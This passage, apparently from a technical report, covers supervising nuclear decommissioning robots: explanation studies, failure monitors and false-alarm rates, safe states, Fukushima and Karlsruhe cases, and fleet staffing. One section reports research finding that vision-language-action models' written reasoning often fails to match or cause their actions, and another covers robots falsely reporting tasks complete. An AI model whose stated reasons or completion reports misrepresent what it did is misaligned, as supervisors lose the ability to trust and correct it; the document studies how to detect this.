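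Participants also rated types of explanation for usefulness from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action, such as the robot being unable to open the dishwasher with its hands full, averaged 4.38. A full list of the robot's current beliefs averaged 3.88, and the overall goal alone averaged 1.59. In the small experiments, people often preferred to hear the goal, but the goals here were broad and participants probably knew them already. A supervisor who already knows the task would learn much more from "withdrawing because the left arm's cable is caught on a bracket" than from "withdrawing to replace the component".

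Wang and colleagues' program keeps a list of the actions a user expects to follow each other. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the program explains it and adds it to the list. This avoids annoying people in a kitchen with repeated explanations, but a supervisor at a reactor may need them. The robot might back away from a bolt once because of high torque and again because of a blocked camera, and the supervisor would need the reason both times.

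People consistently want an explanation after a robot fails. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup. The robot's movements and whether it shook its head varied across six versions, but participants wanted an explanation in all of them. They wanted to know why it had failed and, if it kept moving its arm, what it was trying to do. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 participants compared possible responses, such as an explanation, an apology or a request for help. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded.

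However, Wachowiak and colleagues collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people, and "why" questions had the second-lowest average importance. Questions about how the robot would handle hypothetical situations and how it made sure its actions were correct were rated highest. People with more experience of robots were more likely to ask about difficult situations. The low rating for "why" questions is compatible with the earlier study's result, because that study asked what a robot should do after a particular incident, while this one compared kinds of questions, mostly about robots that were working normally.

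These participants were not nuclear supervisors, and most judged videos or written scenes with nothing at stake. Still, the results suggest that, as a starting point, the software should give a reason automatically when the robot stops, refuses a command or changes its plan, and otherwise only on request. Supervisors should ask "what if" questions during the rehearsal, when there is time to try the answers on a mock-up.

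### Controllers without a readable plan

A learned controller has no human-written plans for an explainer to look up. Engineers train it on examples or by trial and error, as with the robotic glovebox that uses reinforcement learning. One common type is the *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The supervisor can still see the predicted path, signs that the controller is uncertain, and signs that the situation differs from the controller's successful runs.

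The predicted path is the easiest information to use. If the software sets the whole path before the robot moves, as Auriga does, the supervisor can preview it and check for collisions. The path shows little about how contact will go, because a wrench's path looks the same whether or not the thread is about to bind.

A robot's uncertainty is harder to read because many learned controllers choose at random among several good movements, so a change of plan isn't always a fault. A robot can pass a post on the left or the right, but it may hit the post if it keeps switching between the two. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether successive batches of planned movements are consistent. A robot that consistently does the wrong thing would pass this check, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, which answers questions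 about video of the robot, to judge whether the task is progressing. To build Sentinel, engineers need only recordings of successful runs and a description of the task.

Other monitors give each run a score for how far it departs from successful ones. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) calculates the score from activity inside the controller's neural network. If *s(t)* is the score at time *t* and *δ* is a chosen threshold, the alarm sounds at:

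*detection time = the first t at which s(t) > δ*

A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The average detection time includes only the failures the monitor caught, so a monitor that misses the difficult ones can look fast. Buyers should ask for the share of missed failures as well.

A risk score based on the present scene may rise only after things have started to go wrong. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) added a component that predicts risk from the controller's proposed movement before the robot makes it. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and on real robots. They trained the detector on failed runs as well as successful ones, so a nuclear team would have to produce failures on a mock-up.

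When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it catches most failures. Suppose one movement in 100 fails, and the monitor catches 90% of failures but also gives a false alarm on 5% of good movements. In 1,000 movements, it will catch 9 of the 10 failures and give about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms will be real. A supervisor may soon stop taking them seriously. These numbers are invented, and the team has to measure the real ones on its own task. Until then, the monitor can prompt the supervisor to look more closely, but it can't replace a force limit or a slipping clutch.

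### Whether an explanation gives the real cause

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they act. This text reads like the plan that the controller otherwise lacks, but the robot's movements don't always match it, so showing it on the supervisor's screen could mislead. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always right, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. In the paper's illustration, the model writes that it needs to pick up the soup, but the gripper takes the cream cheese.

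Their remedy is to generate several possible movements, simulate the result of each, and have a second model choose the one that best matches the text. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 20% on unfamiliar ones. The method depends on accurate simulation, which would be difficult if a component had a hidden bracket behind it.

A robot can also act in line with the text without acting because of it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied this in driving models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then produce a path. They checked five links in this chain, such as whether the description fitted the picture and whether the path fitted the justification. A language model judged the links and agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87–95% of cases.

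On about 20,000 held-out driving scenes, a model trained only to predict paths accurately had the smallest path error, but all five links held in just 43.4% of its answers. Training that also rewarded consistent reasoning raised this share to 61.4% but slightly increased path error, so path accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of a model's explanations.

The researchers then added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 pictures. If a model's stated reasoning controls its path, adding a hazard should change both. The best model recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason in only 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo, an existing driving model. With one answer per picture, that is about five pictures against three, which is too small a difference to rank the models reliably. Every model did badly. In a scene with a cyclist, one model wrote that it should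 slow down but planned to speed up. The models had never trained on artificial pictures like these, which may have made the results worse.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that an explanation is true. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can produce consistent text while computing its movement without using that text. To test for this, a tester has to change the reasoning text. If "keep lane" is replaced with "turn right", the car should turn right.

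*Fast ECoT* (2025) uses another test, which makes the model act after only part of its reasoning and compares that action with the one it would have chosen after all of its reasoning. A larger difference means the missing steps mattered more. The difference was notably small when the model had written no reasoning, which suggests that much of the action didn't depend on the text. The researchers think this is probably because they started from a model trained to act without reasoning. A large difference would show that the text affects the action, but the text could still give the wrong reason.

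A team can run similar tests on a mock-up. Suppose the work robot's learned controller stops and reports that the torque on bolt 3 is too high. The engineers replay the same situation, changing only the torque reading to a normal value. If the robot turns the bolt, torque was at least part of the cause. If it still stops, the reported cause was wrong or incomplete, and in the real vessel the support engineer would have spent the afternoon working on a bolt that wasn't stuck. The engineers then restore the high reading and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the lighting, to check that the robot still stops.

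## Signalling failures and recovering the robot

Tests on a mock-up can show whether the robot gives the real reasons for its actions. During the job, the team also has to notice failures quickly and then get the robot out. The robot can report an overheated motor, but if it has the wrong position for a wall, it will report no fault.

### Five kinds of failure

An *announced fault* is one that the component itself reports, such as when a motor controller switches off because it is too hot. These faults are the easiest to detect, but the component that raises the alarm may not be the cause. For example, the motor may be hot because a cable is dragging on the arm.

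*Gradual degradation* triggers no fault code until late. Software can detect it by repeating the same unloaded movement at intervals and comparing the motor current each time. Suppose the shoulder motor's current has risen from 4.0 to 4.6 amps in six hours, and the motor cuts out at 5.5 amps. At that rate it will cut out in nine hours, but wear often speeds up, so the team should plan on less. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which is dismantling the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant, monitors the motors of its newest robot arm in a similar way. According to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026), the aim is to withdraw the arm for checks before anything breaks.

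The numbered messages that measure the link's delay also reveal a *lost link*. If none arrives for half a second, the station marks its pictures as out of date, and the robot goes into a state the team chose beforehand. An arm moving at 50 mm/s travels 25 mm in that half-second, before it starts to brake. Until the link returns, the station can show only what the robot should be doing and where it last was.

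When the robot's model of its surroundings is wrong, all its internal checks may still pass. Detecting the error takes a measurement that doesn't depend on that model. For example, the wrist sensor may register contact with metal 25 mm earlier than the digital twin predicted.

The robot may also *report a task complete when it isn't*. An open gripper shows that the robot has let go of an object, but not that the object landed in the waste container, so the team needs a way to check the result, such as a scale under the container.

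The table applies these to the running example. Each message states what failed, what still works, what the robot is doing, how much time the team has and what the team can do.

| Failure | Detection | Message | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced fault | The motor controller's own temperature limit | Left wrist motor off: too hot. Other joints and both grippers work. Both arms are holding the component still. 20 minutes until the left elbow overheats too. Wait, or lower the load onto the stand. | Supervisor; support engineer, with the temperature record |
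| Gradual degradation | Current during a repeated test movement | Shoulder motor current up 15% since the start. Everything works. Robot is undoing bolt 3. About 9 hours left at this rate. Finish the bolt and test again, or withdraw. | Support engineer at once; supervisor before the next step |
| Lost link | No numbered messages for half a second | No data from the work robot. The camera robot works. The work robot should be still, with its grippers closed; last confirmed at 11:42. It must start out by 12:12 because of dose. Look with the camera robot, or try the backup link. | Supervisor and support engineer; plant staff, because the load may not be secure |
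| Wrong belief | Contact earlier than the twin predicted | Contact 25 mm too early: the map is wrong here. Cameras and force sensor work. Robot has stopped and is pressing with 15 newtons. No deadline from the load; start out by 14:24. Back away, then scan again. | Supervisor; owner of the safety case, because the error exceeds the 20 mm allowance |
| False completion | The scale under the container | Robot reports the component in the container, but the scale shows no added weight. Arms and cameras work. Both arms are still, above the container. Start out by 12:12. Look inside before moving. | Supervisor; radiation protection and plant staff, who might otherwise let people in |

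### Why most alarms can be false

The monitor for a learned controller in the earlier example was right in about 15% of its alarms. A much better monitor can do worse if faults are rarer. Suppose a runtime monitor catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on only 1% of sound steps, and one step in 1,000 has a fault. The share of alarms that are real is:

*real share = (fault rate × detection rate) / (fault rate × detection rate + sound-step rate × false-alarm rate)*

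The probability that an alarm signals a real fault is (0.001 × 0.99)/(0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9%. In 100,000 steps there are 100 faults, of which the monitor catches 99, but it also gives 999 false alarms. On 500-step jobs, the supervisor should expect about five false alarms per job and about one true alarm every two jobs.

The same monitor is far more useful where faults are common. If one step in 20 goes wrong while the robot undoes old bolts, 84% of the alarms will be real. The team should therefore estimate the share of real alarms for each kind of step and tell the supervisor. Otherwise, the supervisor might learn to ignore alarms during the easy movements and keep ignoring them while the robot undoes the bolts.

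*Confirmation* means checking an alarm against a second source. If a second monitor has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, counting only the alarms that both raise leaves 98 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so 91% are real. It also means one more missed fault in 100,000 steps. But the errors are rarely independent. If both monitors use the same camera, glare on the steel may cause false alarms in both. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 would remain, and only 16% of the confirmed alarms would be real. A force sensor would be a better check on a camera than another camera.

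Confirmation also takes time. With the stiff wrench from the earlier example, the force rises by 1,000 newtons a second, so waiting 0.3 seconds for a second reading adds 300 newtons. A device that only has to pause the arm should therefore act on the first signal, provided the pause itself is safe. More disruptive decisions, such as withdrawing the robot, can wait for confirmation.

*Grouping* puts alarms with a likely common cause under one heading. A damaged connector at the work robot's shoulder might cut off two cameras, six joint readings and a dosimeter, and the supervisor would get nine alarms within a second. A single heading, "Lost data from the left arm: 9 signals", is easier to act on and points the support engineer to the part that all nine share. The supervisor should still be able to open the separate alarms in one step, because the software may group them wrongly and hide,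 for example, an unrelated gripper fault that occurred in the same second.

An alert's priority should depend on how much harm could follow and how soon, rather than on how badly a component has failed. A slow loss of grip force while the robot holds a load is more urgent than a complete camera failure on the other robot. The loss of grip force should trigger a sound and appear on the main display, while the camera alert can wait until the supervisor needs that view. Priority also has to change with the step of the task, since losing grip force hardly matters when the gripper is empty.

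### When stopping is not safe

An emergency stop mainly protects people near a robot. Nobody is near the work robot, and stopping it may leave a load hanging or, as with JET's boom, block the way out. Radiation also keeps damaging the robot while the team talks. In the example, the dose rate is 10 Sv an hour after the old component comes away, so half an hour of discussion uses up half of the 10 Sv margin in the dose budget.

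The team therefore has to choose a safe state for every step before the job starts.

| Where the robot is | What is wrong with simply stopping | Safe state to reach first |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through the vessel opening | It blocks the way | Fully in or fully out |
| Undoing bolts, with enough left to carry the component | Little, unless the wrench is still under load | Wrench off, arm clear of the component |
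| Last bolt out | The whole weight is on the arms | Component on a stand or in the container |
| Carrying the component | The weight is on the arms, and the dose is rising | Component on the nearest set-down point |
| New component in place, first bolt only started | The component may tilt | Enough bolts in to hold it |

Reaching these states takes equipment as well as software. If there is no stand below the component, the robot has nowhere to put it, and nobody can install one halfway through the job.

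The simplest way for the robot to retreat is to reverse along the path it took in. This works only if the path is still clear and the robot's shape hasn't changed. Carrying a metre-long component changes its shape, so the team needs a separate return path for each load and each tool.

If a motor or the power fails, the team may need a *manual release*, a mechanical way to open a gripper or free a joint. On the work robot, this could be a screw that the other arm can reach with its wrench. Turning the screw bypasses the interlock that keeps the gripper closed, so the procedure must require a support under the load before the arm turns it. The owner of the safety case should approve this procedure in advance.

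If a robot can't move, the team needs another way to pull it out, such as a towing cable or a second machine. At JET, the crew had Mascot and, as a last resort, a manipulator at the opposite port. A second robot can help only if it can reach the broken one and has something to grip. The team should also agree on who may decide to cut off part of the robot or abandon it.

A rehearsal shows whether the failure signals and recovery procedure work and how long recovery takes. The supervisor shouldn't know in advance which fault will occur. If getting the work robot out of the mock-up takes 90 minutes instead of the hour assumed in the dose budget, the latest time to turn back moves from 14:24 to 13:54.

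### The exercise in Karlsruhe

Getting the robot out was one of the hardest parts of the five-day exercise run by KHG, the German nuclear emergency service, and described in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*. The researchers took part as trainee operators. They drove Telemax, a robot with an arm, four cameras and retractable flippers for climbing over obstacles. A second operator followed with a small camera robot to show Telemax from outside, as KHG does on every remote mission. The operators sat in a sealed control room on a truck.

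In the first mission, a warm-up, the operators drove Telemax out of a crowded warehouse and into a dimly lit gazebo, where they stacked six small wooden pieces into a slide and released a steel ball at the top. Poor light, a narrow field of view and delayed pictures made this difficult and stressful.

In the second mission, Telemax had to open a door by hooking a wire loop over the handle and reversing while the arm kept hold. It then climbed a steep ramp at the sill, removed the lid of a shielded container and put a supposedly radioactive object the size of an AA battery inside. Finally, the operator had to close the container, back the robot out over the ramp and shut the door.

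Three trainees did this in about 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed guidance from a team member standing beside the robot to get it out safely. In a real accident, nobody could stand there. As the trainees tired, they made many unnecessary movements.

The researchers attribute the poor performance to having to interpret the pictures while controlling so many joints by hand. Better displays make only the first task easier, so the researchers recommend variable autonomy. The proposal is reasonable, but the exercise didn't test it because KHG's robots had no autonomous functions. The evidence consists of notes, photographs, videos and informal conversations, and the trainees were researchers rather than KHG's operators.

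Even so, the exercise suggests some requirements for the interface. The outside view should remain available until the robot is out, because the operators needed the most help at the end. A failure message should be short and give the next action, since the operator may have been concentrating for an hour. Telemax's operators also had to remember when to extend and retract the flippers. The screen could show the flippers' position and warn the operator before the robot reaches the sill.

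### The debris trials at Fukushima Daiichi

Work at Fukushima Daiichi shows how such failures develop when nobody can stay near the robot for long. Fuel melted in three reactors after the 2011 tsunami. About 880 tons of hazardous material remain inside, according to AFP (2026), and TEPCO has postponed large-scale removal until at least 2037.

TEPCO lost several robots in the early years. In October 2011, Quince's communication cable failed inside the Unit 2 building, and the robot stayed there. Robots also got stuck inside the containment vessels of Unit 1 in 2015 and Unit 2 in 2017, and TEPCO cut their cables and left them. In each case, operators soon knew the robot was in trouble but had no way to retrieve it.

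In 2024, TEPCO tried to collect a first sample of melted fuel from Unit 2 with a telescopic device, a long pole with a gripper at the end. Workers had to connect five pipes behind the device to push it in. On 22 August, just over an hour after work began, a final check on site found the pipes in the wrong order, with pipe 1 in fourth place. The crew could stop safely because the device had not yet passed the isolation valve that closes off the containment vessel. However, Fox News (2024) reports that workers couldn't correct the order within their radiation time limit.

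The mistake was more than three weeks old. The table traces its history, as reported in TEPCO's *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024).

| Date | What happened | What people believed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Workers near their planned dose for the day carried in pipes 2 to 5 and left pipe 1 behind | They reported that all five were in place, and the main contractor's manager accepted this without going to look |
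| 28 July | Workers threaded a cable through pipes 2, 3, 4 and 5 | They thought pipe 1 was already in the device |
| 28–29 July | The manager found the missing pipe and had it placed between pipes 4 and 5 | He took it for pipe 2, which has the same design as 3 and 4, so he thought the order wouldn't matter |
| During the cable work | TEPCO confirmed that the cable was in | It assumed that the order was the same as in training |
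| 22 August | The final check found the wrong order | TEPCO knew what was wrong but TEPCO's *Status of the Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation and Fuel Debris Trial* (2024) records that it was still looking for the cause |

TEPCO learned that the contractor had departed from the plan only when it investigated the stoppage, according to Jiji Press' *デブリ取り出し、来週にも再開 パイプ並び順、一度も確認せず* (2024). Operators in the control room couldn't have discovered the error because they couldn't see the numbers on the pipes. Even workers beside the pipes had trouble reading the numbers through full-face masks, and pipe 1 looks like the others from outside.

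People made this false report, but a robot's report can go wrong in the same way. The report "All five pipes delivered" included no evidence, and it looked more certain each time someone relied on it. A photograph of the five numbers would have revealed the mistake on the first day. The pressure to leave was also predictable, because the dose rate was several millisieverts an hour. TEPCO had rehearsed the robot's work but not the pipe carrying, which it had treated as routine. It later added clearer markings, extended its own checks to the preparatory work and decided to stop any task if it couldn't confirm that the work had gone to plan.

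The trial restarted on 10 September, when the device passed the isolation valve at 7:20 a.m., according to TEPCO's *Commencement of the Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024). A week later, as the team prepared to grip a piece of debris, two of the four cameras, both at the end of the device where the operators needed them most, stopped sending pictures.

This time the team noticed the failure at once because the monitors showed a test pattern of coloured bars. A frozen picture would have been much more dangerous, since the operators might have kept steering by it.

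Finding the fault took longer. TEPCO's *The status of Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024) describes how engineers swapped the cameras' connections to the video converters in the reactor building. The test pattern appeared on whichever monitor was now connected to a bad camera, so the converters and the fibre-optic line to the control room were working and the fault had to be nearer the cameras. By 19 September, two days after the failure, the engineers had narrowed down the fault's location but didn't know its cause.

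Work resumed on 28 October, nearly six weeks after the pictures disappeared, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024). *Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval at Unit 2 Reactor Building* (2025), from Japan's industry ministry (METI), dates the first successful retrieval to 7 November 2024 and the second to 22 April 2025. TEPCO improved the device between the two trials, as the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO to begin second trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2025) reports. The second sample weighed 0.187 grams, and the two together weighed about 0.9 grams.

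### The 22-metre arm in Unit 2

TEPCO's next machine, a 22-metre robot arm weighing 4.6 tonnes, can reach much more of the vessel. Its technology comes from jointed arms used for remote maintenance of a fusion reactor, according to *福島第一原子力発電所２号機原子炉格納容器内部詳細調査におけるアクセス・調査装置ロボットアームの研究開発完了と福島第一原子力発電所への移送について* (2026), an announcement by IRID, the Japanese institute that led the development. A British company began building the arm in 2018, and it arrived at Fukushima Daiichi in April 2026.

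Like JET's boom, the arm has little autonomy. Operators run movement programs that engineers have tested on full-size mock-ups, and watch the joint angles, camera feeds and a virtual model while the arm moves. A separate two-armed manipulator changes the arm's tools and cameras inside a sealed metal enclosure outside the vessel.

The camera failures of 2024 led TEPCO to test the new arm's cameras under radiation. TEPCO (2025) reported in September that some fell short of the manufacturer's stated tolerance, even in conditions matched to the vessel, and that no spares were available. The extra work delayed the start until the financial year that began in April 2026.

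The replacement cameras met their specified radiation tolerance, but this was lower than the dose TEPCO expected during the job. TEPCO (2025) shows their pictures in a test up to about 60,000 grays. The operators are to watch for the picture to deteriorate and replace a camera before it becomes useless. This deals with gradual degradation as well as can be expected, provided the operators agree beforehand how poor the picture can get before they replace the camera.

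In March 2026, Akira Ono, head of TEPCO's decommissioning company, said the company had anticipated operational failures and was taking sufficient countermeasures (The Japan News, *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed*, 2026). That summer, during the last checks in the enclosure, the brake on the arm's third joint failed to release.

A permanent magnet holds this brake closed when the power is off. To free the joint, an electromagnet must cancel the magnet's pull so that a spring can draw the brake plate away. If the power fails, the joint locks and the arm can't fall. But an arm that locks while bent can't come back through the opening, where it has only about 10 to 20 mm of clearance.

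TEPCO checked the possible causes in turn and found that the control system was sending the command, the cables were intact and the voltage was reaching the brake. Neither raising the voltage nor shaking the motor freed the brake. The engineers concluded that the fault was mechanical and that the motor needed replacing, although they hadn't seen inside it. TEPCO had already replaced the joint drives during maintenance, and the replacements had passed tests both separately and in the assembled arm.

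Given this, Ono's confidence looks too strong, but the check did find the fault while the isolation valve was closed and the arm was still outside the vessel. Two months later, it might have found the same fault with the arm inside.

TEPCO plans to withdraw the arm into the enclosure at the first sign of trouble. When the arm has to stay in the vessel, operators keep it straight so it is easier to pull out. If the end of the arm fails, they will cut off the end and recover the rest, which would end the survey. If the arm can't be recovered, TEPCO will consider cutting it off and retrieving the rest of the system, which would take a long time.

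The team has rehearsed some of this in mock-up tests. Operators brought the arm back into the enclosure with all its cameras off, relying on the control program and the virtual model. TEPCO's *２号機 PCV内部調査・試験的取り出し作業の状況* (2026) lists a forced withdrawal among the completed tests. Both tests used a mock-up whose dimensions the engineers knew, so a blind withdrawal from the real vessel would be riskier.

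TEPCO began using the arm on 2 October 2026 after four postponements, according to Yomiuri Shimbun's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). It expects to clear obstacles and survey for three to four months, and to collect a few grams of debris by the end of March 2027. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that the arm will cut through rails and cables in its way with high-pressure water, and that designers will use its three-dimensional data for later equipment. As of 7 October, the arm has been in use for less than a week, which is too short a time to judge its reliability.

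### Plans for AI-controlled robots

Japan's government and TEPCO also want to use autonomous robots controlled by AI. Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, cites a Nikkei report that they will set up a consortium by the end of 2026 to discuss how to do this. AI start-ups, manufacturers and universities are likely to join. Candidates for development include drones that inspect buildings, robots that collect data, and arms that cut and remove pipes. The industry ministry plans a related budget of about 400 billion yen.

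The robots would survey and clear areas too radioactive for people, so that TEPCO can install equipment for the large-scale removal of debris from Unit 3, planned for the 2037 financial year. Autonomy could help there if a shortage of trained operators limits the work. It would not have prevented the stoppages of 2024 or the brake fault of 2026, because none of them resulted from how an operator drove the robot.

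The proposed jobs also carry different risks. A drone that misjudges a doorway may be lost and may block the route for the next one. An arm that cuts the wrong pipe may release contaminated water, so the person who approves the cut should first check the pipe's identity against a source other than the AI's map.

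## Supervising several robots at once

If several of the robots proposed for Fukushima work at the same time, someone has to decide how many one supervisor can look after. Nuclear crews have mostly avoided this question by giving each machine its own operator. JET had one operator for the boom and another for Mascot, and KHG uses a second operator for its camera robot. One person can supervise several robots only if each can work for a while without attention.

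### What a fleet adds

In the Subterranean Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams of robots searched underground courses for objects such as phones, backpacks and dummies. The rules allowed only one person to deal with a team's robots during a run, which put that operator under pressure. In *Lessons learned*, Mitchell, Baniqued and colleagues reviewed the teams' accounts of what went wrong.

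Many of the problems came from divided attention. In some cases, the software reported possible objects 13 times a minute, and the operator might be trying to free a stuck robot at the same time. One team abandoned most of its stuck robots so that the operator could concentrate on the others. A nuclear team can't do this so easily, because an abandoned robot may block the way out.

A robot uses up its dose budget even while it waits for a person. At 5 Sv an hour, it absorbs 1 Sv during a 12-minute wait without doing any work.

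Robots in a fleet can also interfere with each other. Some drove over the radio relays that other robots had dropped, and damaged the network they all used. One tracked robot freed a wheeled robot by bumping into it, but then lost its own position on the map. If robots share a map and one misjudges its position, it can add its scan in the wrong place, and the others will plan their paths around walls that aren't there.

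One fault can stop several robots at once. Robots of the same model may have cameras from the same weak batch or receive the same faulty software update. Even without a fault, four robots that leave the charger together will need to return at about the same time, though the team can avoid this by staggering their departures.

### How many robots one person can supervise

The usual estimate rests on two measurements. *Neglect time* is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the supervisor then needs to get it working again. Suppose these are 12 and 3 minutes. Once the supervisor has dealt with one robot, it can work for 12 minutes, which is enough time to deal with four others. Counting the first robot as well, the limit is five:

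*robots per supervisor = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 12/3 + 1 = 5*

This leaves out the time it takes to switch between robots. The supervisor has to remember what the next robot was doing, find the right camera picture and perhaps wait for a preview to load. If this adds a minute of waiting to each interaction, the limit falls to four:

*robots per supervisor = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 12/(3 + 1) + 1 = 4*

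The waiting time in this formula is time the supervisor can't use for anything else. Time a robot spends queued while the supervisor is busy with another one doesn't belong in the formula, because it delays the robot without taking up the supervisor's time. The team still has to allow for that delay.

Both results are upper limits. With five robots and no switching time, the supervisor spends all of every 15 minutes on interactions and has no time to keep the log, answer the telephone or rest. *Should we get involved?* (Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner, 2025) cites a 2019 simulation by Humann and Pollard in which one operator could effectively control up to three surveillance drones.

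The formulas also assume that the robots are alike. For a mixed fleet, the team can add up the share of the supervisor's time that each robot takes:

*share of time = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)*

In the running example, suppose the camera robot needs one minute of attention after every nine minutes of work, which is 10% of the supervisor's time. The work robot makes two-minute automatic movements, and the supervisor needs two minutes to check each preview, which is another 50%. Together the robots need 60% of the supervisor's time, which leaves 40% spare. When the supervisor controls the work robot manually to undo the first bolt, however, its neglect time is zero and it needs all of the supervisor's time. The camera robot then has to stay where it is, or someone else has to take it over.

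An average neglect time can also be misleading. If a robot works for 13 minutes nine times and for 3 minutes the tenth time, the average is 12 minutes, but a supervisor who returns after 12 minutes will be 9 minutes late the tenth time. The team should measure neglect time on the mock-up for each step of the job and record the shortest times as well as the average.

### Why the average is a poor basis for staffing

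The simple formula works only if the robots need attention in turn, which they rarely do. The table shows what happens if they need it at random moments, with the same averages of 12 and 3 minutes. It uses a standard calculation for machines that share one repairer, which assumes that both times follow exponential distributions. The last column shows what happens if all the robots stop together and each takes three minutes to restart.

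| Robots | Supervisor busy | Average wait for attention | Robots working, on average | Wait for the last robot if all stop together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 0.6 min | 1.5 | 3 min |
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 min | 2.2 | 6 min |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 min | 2.8 | 9 min |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 min | 3.2 | 12 min |

With five robots, each waits almost four minutes for attention on average, and the fifth adds less than half a robot's worth of work. This may be acceptable for robots mapping a corridor but would be a poor arrangement for robots holding loads.

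The last column matters more for safety. Suppose a fault in the shared link stops four robots, and the supervisor needs four minutes for each, including switching time. The supervisor reaches the first robot at once and the others after 4, 8 and 12 minutes. One person can therefore cover three robots if each needs attention within ten minutes, but only two if each needs it within five, although the formula gave a limit of four.

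A team should base its staffing on the faults that can affect several robots at once. For each fault, it should list how long each robot can wait and check that someone can attend to all of them in time. This check may still be optimistic, because an unfamiliar fault usually takes longer to handle than a routine interaction. If the check fails, the team can put a second supervisor on call, run fewer robots or give the robots safe states in which they can wait longer.

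### What happens when the supervisor takes over one robot

When the supervisor takes over one robot, the rest of the fleet has to work without it. Bolarinwa and colleagues simulated this with fleets of 4 to 10 robots on nuclear decommissioning jobs, such as mapping an area, finding high radiation and moving barrels. They ran each arrangement 40 times. In one version, the operator took over a robot to do its existing task. In another, the operator took a robot away for something else, so a different robot had to do its task.

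These are the average numbers of jobs completed, out of a possible seven, when one central program assigned the tasks:

| Robots | No operator | Operator helps with a task | Operator takes a robot away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.85 | 6.37 | 3.85 |
| 10 | 6.45 | 6.88 | 6.20 |

Taking a robot away reduced the small fleet's output by two jobs and the large fleet's by only a quarter of a job, because the large fleet usually had another robot that could do the task. A team that expects to interrupt its robots often could use this result to argue for a spare.

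The benefit of helping is much less certain, because the researchers built it into the model by assuming that an operator cuts a task's difficulty to a third. For a robot with an accumulated dose of 20 and a task difficulty of 60, both on scales that go up to 100, the chance of failure falls from (20 + 60)/200, or 40%, to (20 + 20)/200, or 20%. The operator was also software, so it never got tired or forgot what the other robots were doing. The simulation can help a team compare fleet sizes, but it can't show how many robots a person can supervise.

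### The Glasgow trial in a mock nuclear facility

Researchers from Glasgow, Manchester and other British universities tested a real fleet at RAICo1, a test facility in Cumbria that reproduces obstacles found at Sellafield. Mitchell and colleagues describe the scenario as a routine inspection of a building awaiting decommissioning. The fleet had two wheeled Scout robots, a small drone, a version of the floor-surveying robot CARMA, a Spot with an arm, and a fixed robot arm that handed out tools.

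The mission had four steps:

1. The two Scouts scanned the area with lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The operators compared the scans with the building plans to see what had changed.
2. The drone sent live pictures of a storage drum with a puddle beside it. The digital twin then showed the puddle, with a hazard tag.
3. The operator entered waypoints, and CARMA inspected the area around the drum by itself, using radar and radiation detectors.
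4. The operator sent Spot to the fixed arm, which gave it a gamma detector. The operator then drove Spot to the puddle, where it took readings from the floor up to a height of about 1.2 metres, and drove it back.

The operator chose which robot to send, set its destination and drove Spot for the most delicate part. The twin, which the researchers built with the Unity game engine, put robots from several manufacturers into one interface. The operator could jump to a hazard tag in the virtual building, take direct control of a robot or replay a recorded mission.

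In the clearest measurement, the radar returned a stronger signal from salty water, which stood in for radioactive liquid, than from plain water or dry concrete. That difference could be used to stop a wheeled robot from driving through a leak and spreading it. The gamma readings were simulated because the facility couldn't safely use a real source, and an external tracking system supplied the heights at which Spot took them.

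Mitchell and colleagues also claim that the hazard tags minimised the operator's mental overload, but they report no measurements of workload, situation awareness, reaction times or missed events, and no comparison with another interface. The tags may well help, since they turn a stream of pictures into a list of places to check. But the steps ran one after another, so the operator apparently had to deal with only one or two machines at a time. They also acknowledge that they had less data to display than the teams in the DARPA competition.

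The paper is also unclear about how current the twin was. It describes the data as near real-time, but also states that data went to the twin after the mission because of limits on the wireless network. A twin updated afterwards is useful for writing the inspection report, but a supervisor couldn't use it to notice that a robot had stopped. Problems with the building's Wi-Fi sometimes interfered with starting the robots, even though the facility had several fixed routers. The researchers suggest a mobile 5G hub on a cable. This would improve coverage, but if every robot relied on the same hub, its failure would stop them all at once, which is the hardest situation to staff for.

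Mitchell's later thesis, *Symbiotic Multi-Robot Fleets for Scalable Resilient Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), describes an architecture that can coordinate up to 1,800 robots, sensors and other assets in near real time. That figure refers to connections and data, and has no bearing on how many robots one person can supervise.

### Explaining the plans of robots that build a structure

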